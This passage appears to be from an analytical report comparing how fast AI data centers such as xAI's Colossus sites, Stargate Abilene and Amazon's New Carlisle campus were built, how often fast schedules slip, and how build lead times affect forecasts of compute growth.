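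Colossus 2 took the least time, but it may not have reached a gigawatt first. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had 910 MW of IT power on March 23, 2026, or about 1,090 MW of facility power at the 1.2 ratio Epoch uses for Amazon. Colossus 2 was still well below a gigawatt on April 6. But the New Carlisle date is extrapolated from the pace of earlier buildings, so Colossus 2 could still have been first.

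### Did xAI get faster?

SpaceX's figures suggest that xAI doubled its speed between its two sites. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the first amendment to its prospectus, puts the power draw of an H100 at 1.3 kW including its share of the server, so 100,000 of them need 130 MW. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has 210 MW:

Colossus 1: 130 MW ÷ 122 days ≈ 1.1 MW per day

Colossus 2: 210 MW ÷ 91 days ≈ 2.3 MW per day

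Epoch AI's figures for IT power, counted from the first visible work, give a different result:

Colossus 1: 139 MW ÷ 131 days ≈ 1.1 MW per day

Colossus 2: 239 MW ÷ 192 to 233 days ≈ 1.0 to 1.2 MW per day

The doubling disappears because SpaceX's two counts start at different stages of the work. Switching from server power to IT power is not the cause, since it raises Colossus 2's figure by a larger percentage.

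The result depends somewhat on when Colossus 1 was really finished. If all its chips first ran in late September 2024, as Semafor's sources said, the cluster took 152 to 156 days from the first visible work, a rate of 0.9 MW per day. Colossus 2 would then have been 12 to 40 percent faster, well short of double the speed.

xAI improved more when the builds are measured in computing capacity. It added about 760 H100-equivalents per day with its first cluster at Colossus 1 and about 1,190 to 1,450 per day with its first at Colossus 2, which is 1.6 to 1.9 times as many. Most of this gain came from Nvidia's newer chips, which do more calculations per watt. xAI's crews installed electrical capacity at roughly the same pace as before.

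The large acceleration came after the 91 days. By day 472, Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power, an average of 2.0 MW per day since land clearing began. Colossus 1 had 340 MW on day 454. xAI built nearly three times as much capacity at its second site in about the same time.

Calculating the pace of construction from two neighboring images is misleading. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 456 MW in the 70 days between April 6 and June 15, 2026, or 6.5 MW per day. But some of the cooling equipment for that capacity was already under construction in January, so that rate measures how quickly xAI brought finished capacity into use. The average from October to June, a period that includes more of the construction, was about 3.0 MW per day.

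SpaceX's own measure of growth uses another end event, the installation of GPUs. Its "Nameplate Compute Draw" multiplies the number of installed GPUs by the power each one needs, and SpaceX warns that the result does not represent actual consumption. The measure reached 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026. Six days later, Epoch AI estimated that the two Memphis sites had 830 MW of operating IT power. Both figures could be right if xAI had installed chips for the next phase but had not yet started them. Comparing SpaceX's installed chips with a competitor's operating chips would favor SpaceX.

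### Four competitors

The table below applies the procedure to xAI's sites and five others. The figures for those five come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*. All capacities are IT power, and all counts start with the first visible work.

| Site | First visible work | Days to first operation | Capacity then | Days to 200 MW | Days to 600 MW |
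|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 24, 2024 | 89 to 109 | 35 MW | 131 to 299 | Complete at 340 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 28, 2025 | 192 to 233 | 239 MW | 192 to 233 | 402 to 472 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 31, 2024 | About 483 | 103 MW | 483 to 572 | 788 to 832 |
| New Carlisle | February 9, 2024 | 500 to 616 | 398 MW | 500 to 616 | 616 to 683 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 9, 2023 | About 919 | 321 MW | About 919 | 1,132 to 1,162 |
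| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 14, 2023 | 1,007 | 369 MW | 1,007 | More than 1,200 |
| Meta Prometheus | April 14, 2022 | 1,255 to 1,279 | 76 MW | 1,279 to 1,375 | 1,600 to 1,691 |

Abilene's timeline has the best support from company statements. Crusoe, the developer, announced that the first phase was live on September 30, 2025, four days after Epoch AI's date. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in April 2026 that 200 MW was operational, and in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) likewise reports that operations at the Atlanta site began in October 2025. Microsoft itself gave the opening date of the Wisconsin site.

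The Wisconsin site shows why unfinished projects belong in the table. Among the five sites that have reached 600 MW, the median build time is Abilene's, at 788 to 832 days. Adding Wisconsin, whose second building Epoch AI expects in February 2027, raises the median to between 960 and 997 days. Wisconsin's delay was partly Microsoft's choice, because the company paused the second phase in January 2025 and later redesigned part of the site.

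DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction of Amazon's site began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. That would be about 1.9 MW per day, close to SpaceX's figure for Colossus 2. But land clearing had begun in February 2024, about seven months before that count starts. Measured from the first visible work, the rate was 0.6 to 0.8 MW per day. The same article calls the campus fully operational in October 2025, when only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

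These start dates are not perfectly equivalent. Stargate Abilene was a greenfield build, but the site already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022, that could power the first two buildings after an expansion in 2024. The developer QTS built the Atlanta site with Microsoft as its tenant, so some of the early work may have come before Microsoft settled on its design. The start date for Prometheus is the least useful because it marks the clearing of land for two conventional Meta buildings in 2022, on a campus where Meta had first broken ground in 2017, according to Cleanview. The site's 1,255 days to first operation are therefore a poor measure of how quickly Meta can build an AI cluster once it decides to.

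### How much of xAI's lead comes from its buildings

xAI's sites had standing buildings, while crews at New Carlisle and Abilene had to put up new ones. One way to allow for this is to add the time a new shell would have taken at Colossus 2, which brings its first cluster to between 299 and 441 days. That is still less than the 483 to 616 days that Abilene and New Carlisle took to reach 200 MW. Adding the same delay to the 600 MW figure gives 509 to 680 days, compared with 616 to 683 at New Carlisle. At that size, xAI might have had a lead of several months or none at all.

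The adjustment matters even more for the rate. If it had been built on bare land, the first cluster at Colossus 2 would have averaged 0.5 to 0.8 MW per day, about the same as the first seven buildings at New Carlisle. Amazon took longer to start there but opened more capacity at once.

Counting from the first rack also removes building construction from the comparison. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and the first building, with 103 MW, was fully operational around September 26. That is 88 to 117 days, or 0.9 to 1.2 MW per day. At Colossus 1, 61 days passed between the inferred arrival of the first rack and Musk's announcement, which gives 2.3 MW per day. If the full cluster was not running until late September, the rate was 1.6 to 1.7 MW per day. xAI therefore installed and started its hardware between 1.4 and 2.6 times as fast as Oracle.

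This is the best evidence that xAI's crews worked unusually fast, but it has limits. Oracle was installing racks that hold 72 GPUs each and need far more liquid cooling than the H100 servers at Colossus 1, and Oracle had only one building ready to fill.

A comparison by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also holds when both builds are measured to the same stage. They wrote that xAI built in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Their six months run from the purchase of the Colossus 2 warehouse on March 7, 2025 to an August 22 image showing 119 chillers on site, while the 15 months are close to the time Abilene took to reach first operation, a later stage. Epoch AI saw chillers in place at Abilene's first building on June 28, 2025, day 393. The equivalent for Colossus 2 is day 175 at the latest. xAI reached this stage about twice as fast, with roughly twice the cooling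 capacity, although it started with an existing building.

### Meta's tents

Meta has found another way to avoid waiting for a building. Fast Company quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that he did not want to spend four years on concrete buildings, so Meta began putting GPU clusters in "weatherproof tents". These tents, which the company calls rapid deployment structures, are long halls of waterproof fabric on an aluminum frame. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that they use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators.

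The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* gives a build time of three months. The figure comes from Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, which uses city permits to date the construction of five tents at Prometheus, each about 125,000 square feet, to between April and June 2026. Cleanview also says using tents has halved the time Meta needs to build computing capacity, compared with two to three years for the first five buildings on the site.

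The dates do not fit all of the tents, because Epoch AI had already seen five with finished roofs in January 2026. Cleanview probably means the next group, where Epoch AI first noticed work on March 12 and saw five more roofs by May 18. Those five took roughly two to four months, so three months is a reasonable figure for putting up a tent.

But a tent is only a shell, and the chips inside need power. Most of the tents depend on gas plants that a contractor is building next to them:

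| Tents | Shell | First operation |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings 7 to 10 | Complete by May 18, 2026 | By August 31, 2026 |
| Building 18 | Roof complete within 135 days of land clearing | Expected November 30, 2026, day 547 |
| Buildings 22 to 26 | Roofs complete after about two to four months | Expected by July 2028 |

An infrared drone video from August 31 is unusually direct evidence that the first four tents, Buildings 7 to 10, were working. Their roof vents glowed with heat, while those of the two neighboring tents stayed dark. The video also suggested that turbines with about 69 percent of the plant's capacity were running, which is consistent with four of the six tents working.

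Those four tents added 103 MW of IT power. Cleanview says their power plant was approved and its construction began in June 2025. Counting from then, the capacity took 14 to 15 months, about half the time Meta's conventional buildings took, as Cleanview says. The first building at Abilene took a similar time, 16 months, to provide the same 103 MW. Using tents meant Meta didn't have to wait for a shell, just as using the Electrolux factory did for xAI, but Meta then had to wait for electricity. xAI had avoided most of that wait by using mobile generators.

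A company that uses a fast construction method at one site can still be slow at others. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027*, a satellite review of 138 projects, found that the quickest was a Meta site that used fabric tents, the first of which appeared 56 days after land clearing began. But Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry average. SynMax treats the tents as outliers when it calculates typical build times.

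### How the ranking changes

The ranking of the sites depends on what the reader wants to know. Time to first operation shows how soon a company can start using a new site. Colossus 1 is clearly first by this measure, but the measure favors sites that open with a small first stage. Abilene is slightly ahead of New Carlisle because its date is for one 103 MW building, while Amazon's date for New Carlisle is for seven buildings with almost four times the capacity.

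Time to a fixed size is more useful for estimating when a training run of a certain scale could begin. At 200 MW, the ranges for the two Colossus sites overlap, so neither is clearly faster, and the same is true of Abilene and New Carlisle. At 600 MW, Colossus 2 is well ahead and New Carlisle is second. The exact threshold matters because capacity rises in large steps as buildings open. Abilene, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta all passed 600 MW with less than 40 MW to spare, so an error of a few percent in Epoch AI's estimates could move the dates they reached it by months.

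Average capacity added per day is the best of the three for estimating how much a site contributes to the total supply:

| Site | IT power | Days since first visible work | MW per day | H100-equivalents per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 472 | 2.0 | 2,360 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 983 | 1.1 | 830 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 884 | 0.9 | 1,150 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 454 | 0.7 | 610 |
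| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 1,162 | 0.5 | 660 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 1,691 | 0.4 | 460 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 1,007 | 0.4 | 440 |

Colossus 1 falls to fourth place because it started quickly and then grew slowly. Abilene overtakes New Carlisle in H100-equivalents because the Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle do fewer calculations per watt than the Nvidia chips at Abilene. The H100-equivalent column is more useful for readers interested in AI training, and the megawatt column is more useful for those interested in construction.

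A campus can add many megawatts per day even if each building takes a long time. Abilene's first building took 483 days to supply 103 MW, or 0.2 MW per day. The average for the whole campus is more than four times higher because crews worked on several buildings at once. Epoch AI thinks the third and fourth buildings took about as long as the first. A company with enough money, workers and power can raise its rate by constructing more buildings at the same time, without shortening the wait for its first chip.

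Colossus 2 added almost twice as many megawatts per day as New Carlisle. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so the gap could disappear if its estimate is too high for Colossus 2 and too low for New Carlisle. That is unlikely, because SpaceX's own power figures support the estimate for Colossus 2.

xAI's lead in build speed is therefore real, and it is largest for a company that is free to use existing buildings and mobile turbines. A lead in speed is not the same as a lead in size, however. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946 MW, because Amazon had started a year earlier. By about the end of the month, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and moved it back into first place.

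## How often fast schedules are met

A company that bases its next cluster's schedule on xAI's build times is using some of the fastest projects on record as its benchmark. Most projects take longer, and many that aim for similar speed finish late.

### Why the fastest build is a poor guide

Suppose that data centers take a median of 24 months to build, so half of all projects finish sooner and half later. Suppose also that build times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of those logarithms is 0.4. This shape suits construction because a project can run years late but cannot finish before it starts. About two thirds of projects then take between 16 and 36 months:

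24 × e^(−0.4) ≈ 16 months

24 × e^(0.4) ≈ 36 months

The fastest of 100 such projects will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the median:

24 × e^(−0.4 × 2.5) ≈ 9 months

The builders in this example all have equally good methods. One project finishes in nine months because its permits came early, its parts arrived on time and the weather was good. The record time also gets shorter as the number of projects grows. The fastest of ten projects would typically take about 13 months and the fastest of 1,000 less than seven months, while the median stays at 24 months.

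Colossus 1 took 131 days, or just over four months, from the first visible work to Musk's announcement, which is too fast for ordinary variation between projects to explain. But xAI started with an existing building. Had it needed a new shell, the project would have taken an estimated 269 to 339 days, or about 9 to 11 months, close to the fastest of 100 ordinary projects in the example. The example's median and spread are only illustrative, so it doesn't show that xAI was lucky, only that a head start and ordinary variation could account for much of a record that looks extraordinary.

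Record build times look more typical than they are because companies announce the builds that finish quickly and seldom publicize the ones that don't. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, gives two examples. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the land. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Neither project has been in the news since.

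### Typical build times

The best available data on ordinary projects comes from SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which covers 138 sites that were due to open in 2025 with a total capacity of 9 GW. SynMax recorded when crews cleared the land, when the first structure appeared and when construction was complete. The median time from land clearing to completion in SynMax's data was about 18 months, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*.

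Other organizations give different figures, mostly because they measure different parts of a project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* uses a median of two to two and a half years for a campus to reach 1 GW. Goldman Sachs, quoted by the American Public Power Association, counts from the day a developer has its permits. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, gives a typical construction time without defining its start or end.

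| Source | What the time covers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Construction | 12 to 18 months |
| SynMax | Land clearing to completion | About 18 months |
| Goldman Sachs | Permits to completion | 18 to 24 months |
| Epoch AI | Land clearing to 1 GW | 24 to 30 months |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Land purchase to delivery | Can exceed four years |

SynMax also reports that the median has become five months shorter. It describes this as the gap between older planning assumptions and what happened in 2025, so some of the improvement may come from correcting assumptions that were too cautious. Its median also excludes extreme delays.

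SynMax reports that large campuses were finished as quickly as small ones, and it advises planners to stop allowing extra time for larger projects. The evidence is weaker than the number of projects suggests, because 94 percent of the sample were large campuses, which left few small ones for comparison.

### Schedules that slipped

Historically, about 72 percent of data centers due within the next four quarters have opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs research quoted by the American Public Power Association. For projects further from completion, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts a lower rate, with only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity due in the next one to two years arriving on time. These figures cover schedules of every kind. Unusually fast schedules are probably met less often, because they leave less time to recover from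 a late delivery.

A data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius is a well-documented attempt at a record. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. It chose precast concrete and prefabricated equipment to save time. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the project from the companies' statements and satellite images. Crews put up the shell very quickly, but late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than the shell. In September, an executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered. An image from December 15 shows that chillers for the second half were still missing.

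Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that all 50 MW were ready in January or February 2026, after 10 to 11 months, which is at least two and a half times the four-month target. DataOne's dated targets allowed more time, with 25 MW due by July and 50 MW by September. The first 25 MW were ready around October, about three months late, and the whole building was four to five months late. DataOne had also promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, when only about 25 MW was running.

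DataOne missed its schedule but still finished in 10 to 11 months, faster than most of its competitors. Prefabrication helped most with the shell, which then had to wait for chillers and electrical work, as Meta's tents had to wait for electricity.

The schedule for Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, which it was building for the cloud company CoreWeave, slipped in smaller steps. In late 2024, Core Scientific planned to start delivering capacity at its CoreWeave sites, including Denton, by the middle of 2025. It then reported permitting problems and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 hardware, and told investors it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. In the summer it blamed weather and construction for further delays. On October 29, several buildings at Denton still had no chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss the 250 MW target.

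Money and experience don't remove the risk of delay. Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus planned for Oracle, was supposed to start operating in late 2026. Its developers planned two gas plants on the site and designed each to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source of pollution. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the permit applications and switched to fuel cells, but these need gas from an unbuilt pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators began a full review of the route. In June, Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power before 2029. On-site generation saved xAI a long wait partly because xAI installed mobile turbines without first getting the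 kind of permit that delayed Oracle.

xAI has missed a schedule of its own. In the same January post in which he described Colossus 2 as a gigawatt cluster, Musk promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April 2026. On April 6 the site had at most 686 MW of facility power, less than half of what he promised. The 1,246 MW of IT power that Epoch AI gives for late November corresponds to 1,620 to 1,744 MW of facility power. Colossus 2 therefore passed 1.5 GW by this measure between mid-June and late November, one and a half to seven months late. If Musk meant IT power, the delay is longer, because in August Epoch AI did not expect 1.5 GW until February 2027.

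### Projections for the first gigawatt sites

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI published the month it expected each of five American sites to reach 1 GW of facility power. The projections relied on construction progress as well as company plans, so they should have been more realistic than announcements alone. The delays in the table below start at the end of the projected month.

| Site | Projected month | Epoch AI's later estimate | Result |
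|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | February 9 to March 23, 2026 | 9 to 51 days late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April 6 to June 15, 2026 | 37 to 107 days late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Complete in June 2026 at 763 to 890 MW | Stopped short of 1 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 | At least seven months late |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | September 10 to November 1, 2026 | 41 to 93 days late |

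No site reached 1 GW on time, but three were at most about three and a half months late, which is respectable for projects of this size. These were short forecasts, however. Epoch AI made its New Carlisle forecast less than three months before the projected date, and the actual wait was 10 to 58 percent longer than forecast. The wait was 32 to 92 percent longer for Colossus 2 and 15 to 35 percent longer for Abilene.

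Fairwater Atlanta involves a different kind of error. Epoch AI now estimates that the completed site has 636 MW of IT power, which means less than 1 GW of facility power even with the high cooling overhead used for the top of the range. Crews are building two more shells there, so the site could still grow, but nobody outside the project knows whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

Part of the delay at Prometheus comes from a change in which buildings Epoch AI counts. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent in April 2026 that it had wrongly assumed were for AI, including buildings it had credited with 129,000 H100s. At the 1.39 kW of IT power per chip that Epoch AI uses for Colossus 1, those chips would need about 180 MW. Adding them back would bring Prometheus to about 1 GW of facility power when the buildings due by November 30 opened, which would still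 be about six months late.

At Abilene, Epoch AI overestimated even what was already running. It had expected four buildings to be operating from April 1, but Oracle's April 22 statement implied that only two were. Epoch AI then moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November. The new estimate is based on the pace of earlier buildings, so the true delay could be longer.

xAI had its own projection for Colossus 2, of 12 months from the start of construction to 1 GW. The site took 402 to 472 days, or about 13 to 15.5 months. That made it both the fastest of the gigawatt sites and 10 to 29 percent slower than xAI had planned.

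Companies rarely admit to delays of this kind. In April, SynMax reported possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center sites. Oracle replied that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time" (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*). Another developer, SB Energy, said its site in Milam County, Texas, was on pace to be among the fastest of its kind. Epoch AI expects that site to be fully operational at the end of 2028, more than three years after crews began clearing the land.

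Oracle may have met a private schedule that was later than Epoch AI's projections. Outsiders can't check, because the Stargate partners don't publish their timelines, and neither do Amazon or Meta, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. The developer QTS does report the status of its projects on its website, and Sightline used this to work out that about a quarter of QTS's nearly 5 GW pipeline was still under construction after its promised date.

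### The 2026 dispute over delays

In early 2026, Sightline predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the world's large data center capacity due that year would be late. It counted 16 GW due across about 140 projects, with only 5 GW under construction. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that about 5 of the 12 GW due in the United States was under construction. Other outlets then reported that half of all American data centers due that year faced delay or cancellation.

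Sightline's data did not support the claim about cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted nine canceled projects in a database of 777 and expected more capacity to open in 2026 than in 2025, when a record of nearly 6 GW opened.

The predicted share of delayed capacity is also lower than the construction count implies. If building takes 12 to 18 months, almost none of the 11 GW without visible construction in February could open by December, so about 69 percent of the total would be late. Sightline's prediction of 30 to 50 percent implies that 3 to 6 GW of that capacity would open on time. Some of those projects would have to be built exceptionally fast, or already have been under construction without Sightline noticing.

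Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction, and say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They also argue that Sightline's list is weighted toward speculative projects by inexperienced developers, which were never likely to open in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast for the capacity that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America by about 1 percent, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5 percent.

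The first criticism is well supported. SynMax puts American additions in 2025 at about 11 GW, nearly twice what Sightline counted for the whole world, though Sightline's restriction to sites above 50 MW announced since 2024 may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that five large AI campuses (Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus) together added about 2.7 GW of IT power, or roughly 3.5 GW of facility power, between mid-January and the end of November 2026. They would account for about 70 percent of Sightline's 5 GW, leaving very little for all other large projects in the world.

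In June, the investment bank Jefferies found twice as much capacity due in the United States as Sightline had, and more than twice as much under construction, according to The Register. Even so, only half of the capacity due was under construction, so the higher count doesn't mean that most announced projects are on time. SynMax found that nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, had once been announced to open in 2026. It expected about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, to open that year.

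| Source | Due in 2026 | Under construction or likely to open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, worldwide | 16 GW | 5 GW under construction | 31% |
| Sightline Climate, United States | 12 GW | 5 GW under construction | 42% |
| Jefferies, United States | 24 GW | 12 GW under construction | 50% |
| SynMax | More than 30 GW | About 10 GW likely to open | About a third |

Sightline and SemiAnalysis are partly answering different questions. Sightline estimates how much of the announced capacity will open on time. SemiAnalysis first discounts the announcements it doesn't believe, then estimates how much capacity will open, so many announced projects can fail without changing its estimate. Sightline's analyst told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies, and SemiAnalysis found the same.

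SemiAnalysis's small revisions are weaker evidence than they seem. A stable forecast can be wrong, and delays at some sites can cancel out unexpected progress at others. Knuhtsen and colleagues also count their forecast of CoreWeave's capacity at the end of 2026 as a success because it matched the company's own guidance, but in June no one could yet check either number against the capacity CoreWeave would have running.

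Both firms sell the data they are arguing about. Sightline used its prediction to promote a power industry newsletter it launched in March, and SemiAnalysis used its article, which ends at a paywall, to promote its data center model. Sightline attracts attention by finding delays that others missed, while SemiAnalysis does so by showing that cheaper forecasts are unreliable. Neither publishes enough of its data for an outsider to repeat the count.

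A full count for 2026 won't be possible until the year ends, and the mid-year figures are inconclusive. Network World's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* reported in July on an outlook from Currence, which appears to be Sightline under a new name. The outlook listed 5 of 16 GW as under construction, the same figures as in February. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the largest American markets had 10.9 GW of capacity in the first half of the year. That is the total in those markets, so it doesn't show how much opened in 2026 or whether it opened on time.

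### Skill or luck

xAI's two fast builds are very unlikely to be luck. If the first had been, the second should have been about average, but the first cluster at Colossus 2 opened 192 to 233 days after the first visible work, again far below SynMax's median of 18 months. With that median and the spread of 0.4 from the earlier example, about one project in 6,000 would be as fast as Colossus 1 and at most one in 60 as fast as Colossus 2. The comparison favors xAI somewhat, because SynMax counts to the end of construction and the xAI times end when a first cluster opens, but not enough to change this conclusion.

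The existing buildings explain much of this. If the time to build a new shell is added, about 4 to 12 percent of projects would match Colossus 1, and 6 to 29 percent would match the first cluster at Colossus 2. The chance that an average builder would achieve both is between one in 400 and one in 30. Many companies build data centers, so one of them could achieve both by chance.

xAI's repeated speed is therefore strong evidence that its method works, and weaker evidence that its crews are faster than other companies' crews. Finding an empty building and bringing in mobile turbines is a skill in the sense that xAI can do it again, but its competitors can copy it. The more direct evidence about crews is that xAI installed hardware at Colossus 1 faster than Oracle did at Abilene, and that comparison covers only one site for each company.

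Other fast builders have been less consistent. Meta set a record with its tent build but has been slower on projects elsewhere, and SynMax concludes from this that the construction method matters more than the company. One record is not enough to tell whether the method or luck was responsible, but Meta's slower projects do show that a company's best time is a poor predictor of its next one.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe's first two buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, faster than any others it had measured. But Epoch AI estimates that the second building was not fully operational until late December 2025, about 15 months after vertical construction began. Cleanview also reports that OpenAI's later sites have been slower than its competitors'. Those sites have different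 developers, locations and power supplies, so OpenAI's average may be getting worse even if Crusoe is building as fast as before.

The third building at Colossus 2 will be a better test of xAI's construction speed, because the company has to build the shell itself. If xAI finishes in February 2027, as Epoch AI projected, it will have taken about a third less time than SynMax's median, assuming crews started clearing the land around the time of the permit.

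## What build times add to forecasts of compute growth

xAI can repeat its method and competitors can copy it, so it is tempting to conclude that AI computing capacity will grow faster than people expected. But lead time describes a single project. Growth depends on throughput, the capacity that a company or the whole industry completes each year, and a shorter lead time does not always raise it.

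### How lead time affects throughput

Suppose that every project takes the same time L, and that a company has W gigawatts under construction today. After a period of length L, the company will have finished all of those projects and none that it starts after today. It therefore completes exactly W gigawatts in that period, at an average rate of:

throughput = W ÷ L = capacity under construction ÷ average build time

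If some projects take longer than others, the relation still holds for long-run averages. Operations researchers call it Little's law.

A company with 1,200 MW under construction and a build time of 12 months completes 100 MW a month. If it halves its build time and keeps 1,200 MW under construction, it completes 200 MW a month. But it must then also start 200 MW a month, which takes twice as many chips and transformers and twice as much money. If it still starts only 100 MW a month, it finishes 600 MW earlier than planned, then returns to completing 100 MW a month with half as much under construction.

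### The one-time gain from faster building

In a growing industry, the result is similar. Let S0 be the capacity that companies start per year at time zero, and let starts grow at rate g. Projects that finish at time t began at time t − L, so:

capacity completed per year = S0 × e^(g(t − L))

If every builder cuts its lead time by D, this becomes:

S0 × e^(g(t − L + D)) = e^(gD) × S0 × e^(g(t − L))

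Companies now complete e^(gD) times as much capacity each year as they otherwise would have, and total capacity approaches the same multiple of what it would have been. The growth rate is still g.

If starts double every 10 months, g is about 0.83 per year. A cut of 20 months, roughly the difference between SpaceX's two-year benchmark and its 122 days, is worth two doublings:

e^(0.83 × 20 ÷ 12) ≈ 4

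The industry would have four times as much capacity on any date and reach each level 20 months sooner. After that, capacity would still double every 10 months.

The headline figures could support at most a fourfold gain. Reusing a factory saved xAI an estimated four and a half to seven months. If every company could save that much time, capacity would be 37 to 62 percent higher, but there are not enough empty factories.

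For a while after builders switch to a faster method, slow projects started under the old method finish alongside quick ones started under the new one, so capacity grows unusually fast. A trend fitted to those months would overstate later growth.

### When revenue pays for the next cluster

Faster building can raise the growth rate itself if a company uses the revenue from finished clusters to pay for new ones. Let K be its finished capacity, and let each gigawatt earn enough in a year to pay for *a* new gigawatts. The company then starts a × K gigawatts a year, which open after a delay of L:

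rate of change of K at time t = a × K(t − L)

If K grows at a steady rate g, this equation reduces to:

g × e^(gL) = a

A shorter L now gives a higher g, because money returns to the company sooner and it can spend it again.

| New capacity funded per year, *a* | Build time, L | Growth rate, g | Capacity after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 0.43 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 4 months | 0.77 | 2.2 times |
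| 2 | 2 years | 0.60 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.30 | 3.7 times |

SpaceX comes closest to this case because it rents out much of its capacity at high prices. Its finance chief told investors that new computing investments pay for themselves in less than a year, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX’s Q2 takeaways*. If that is right and SpaceX reinvests everything, *a* is above 1.

Other estimates leave more doubt. In the SemiAnalysis article *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) expect SpaceX to charge $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt per year. They also expect payback within a year, but their cost estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt gives an *a* of only 0.6 to 1.0. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) derives a lower cost of $22.5 to $34.5 billion per gigawatt from SpaceX's accounts and spending plans.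 At the same prices, *a* would be between 0.9 and 2.2. These figures ignore operating costs, so 2 is close to the highest value SpaceX could hope for.

The formula applies only when a company's own income limits how much it can build. Many companies can raise money before their last project has earned any. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes research from June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on its computing capacity. For companies like these, building faster does not provide much additional money.

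If chip supply limits growth in computing capacity, faster construction can only shorten the delay between the sale of chips and their use. Epoch AI assumes that this delay is about three months. If capacity doubles every seven months, eliminating the delay would produce a one-time increase in working capacity of about 35 percent (2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35). A company that builds faster can get more chips only if the manufacturer makes more or other customers get fewer.

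The same reasoning applies to turbines and transformers. Labor is a partial exception, because crews that finish early can move to another site. But a company that builds quickly by hiring more electricians for each project may have nobody to spare for the next one.

### Epoch AI's argument for a slowdown

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times would get longer and slow the growth of computing capacity. Investors do not know what a much larger cluster would earn, so Epoch AI expects them to expand in steps of perhaps ten times, and to see the returns on each step before paying for the next. Larger steps also run into slower kinds of work:

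| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
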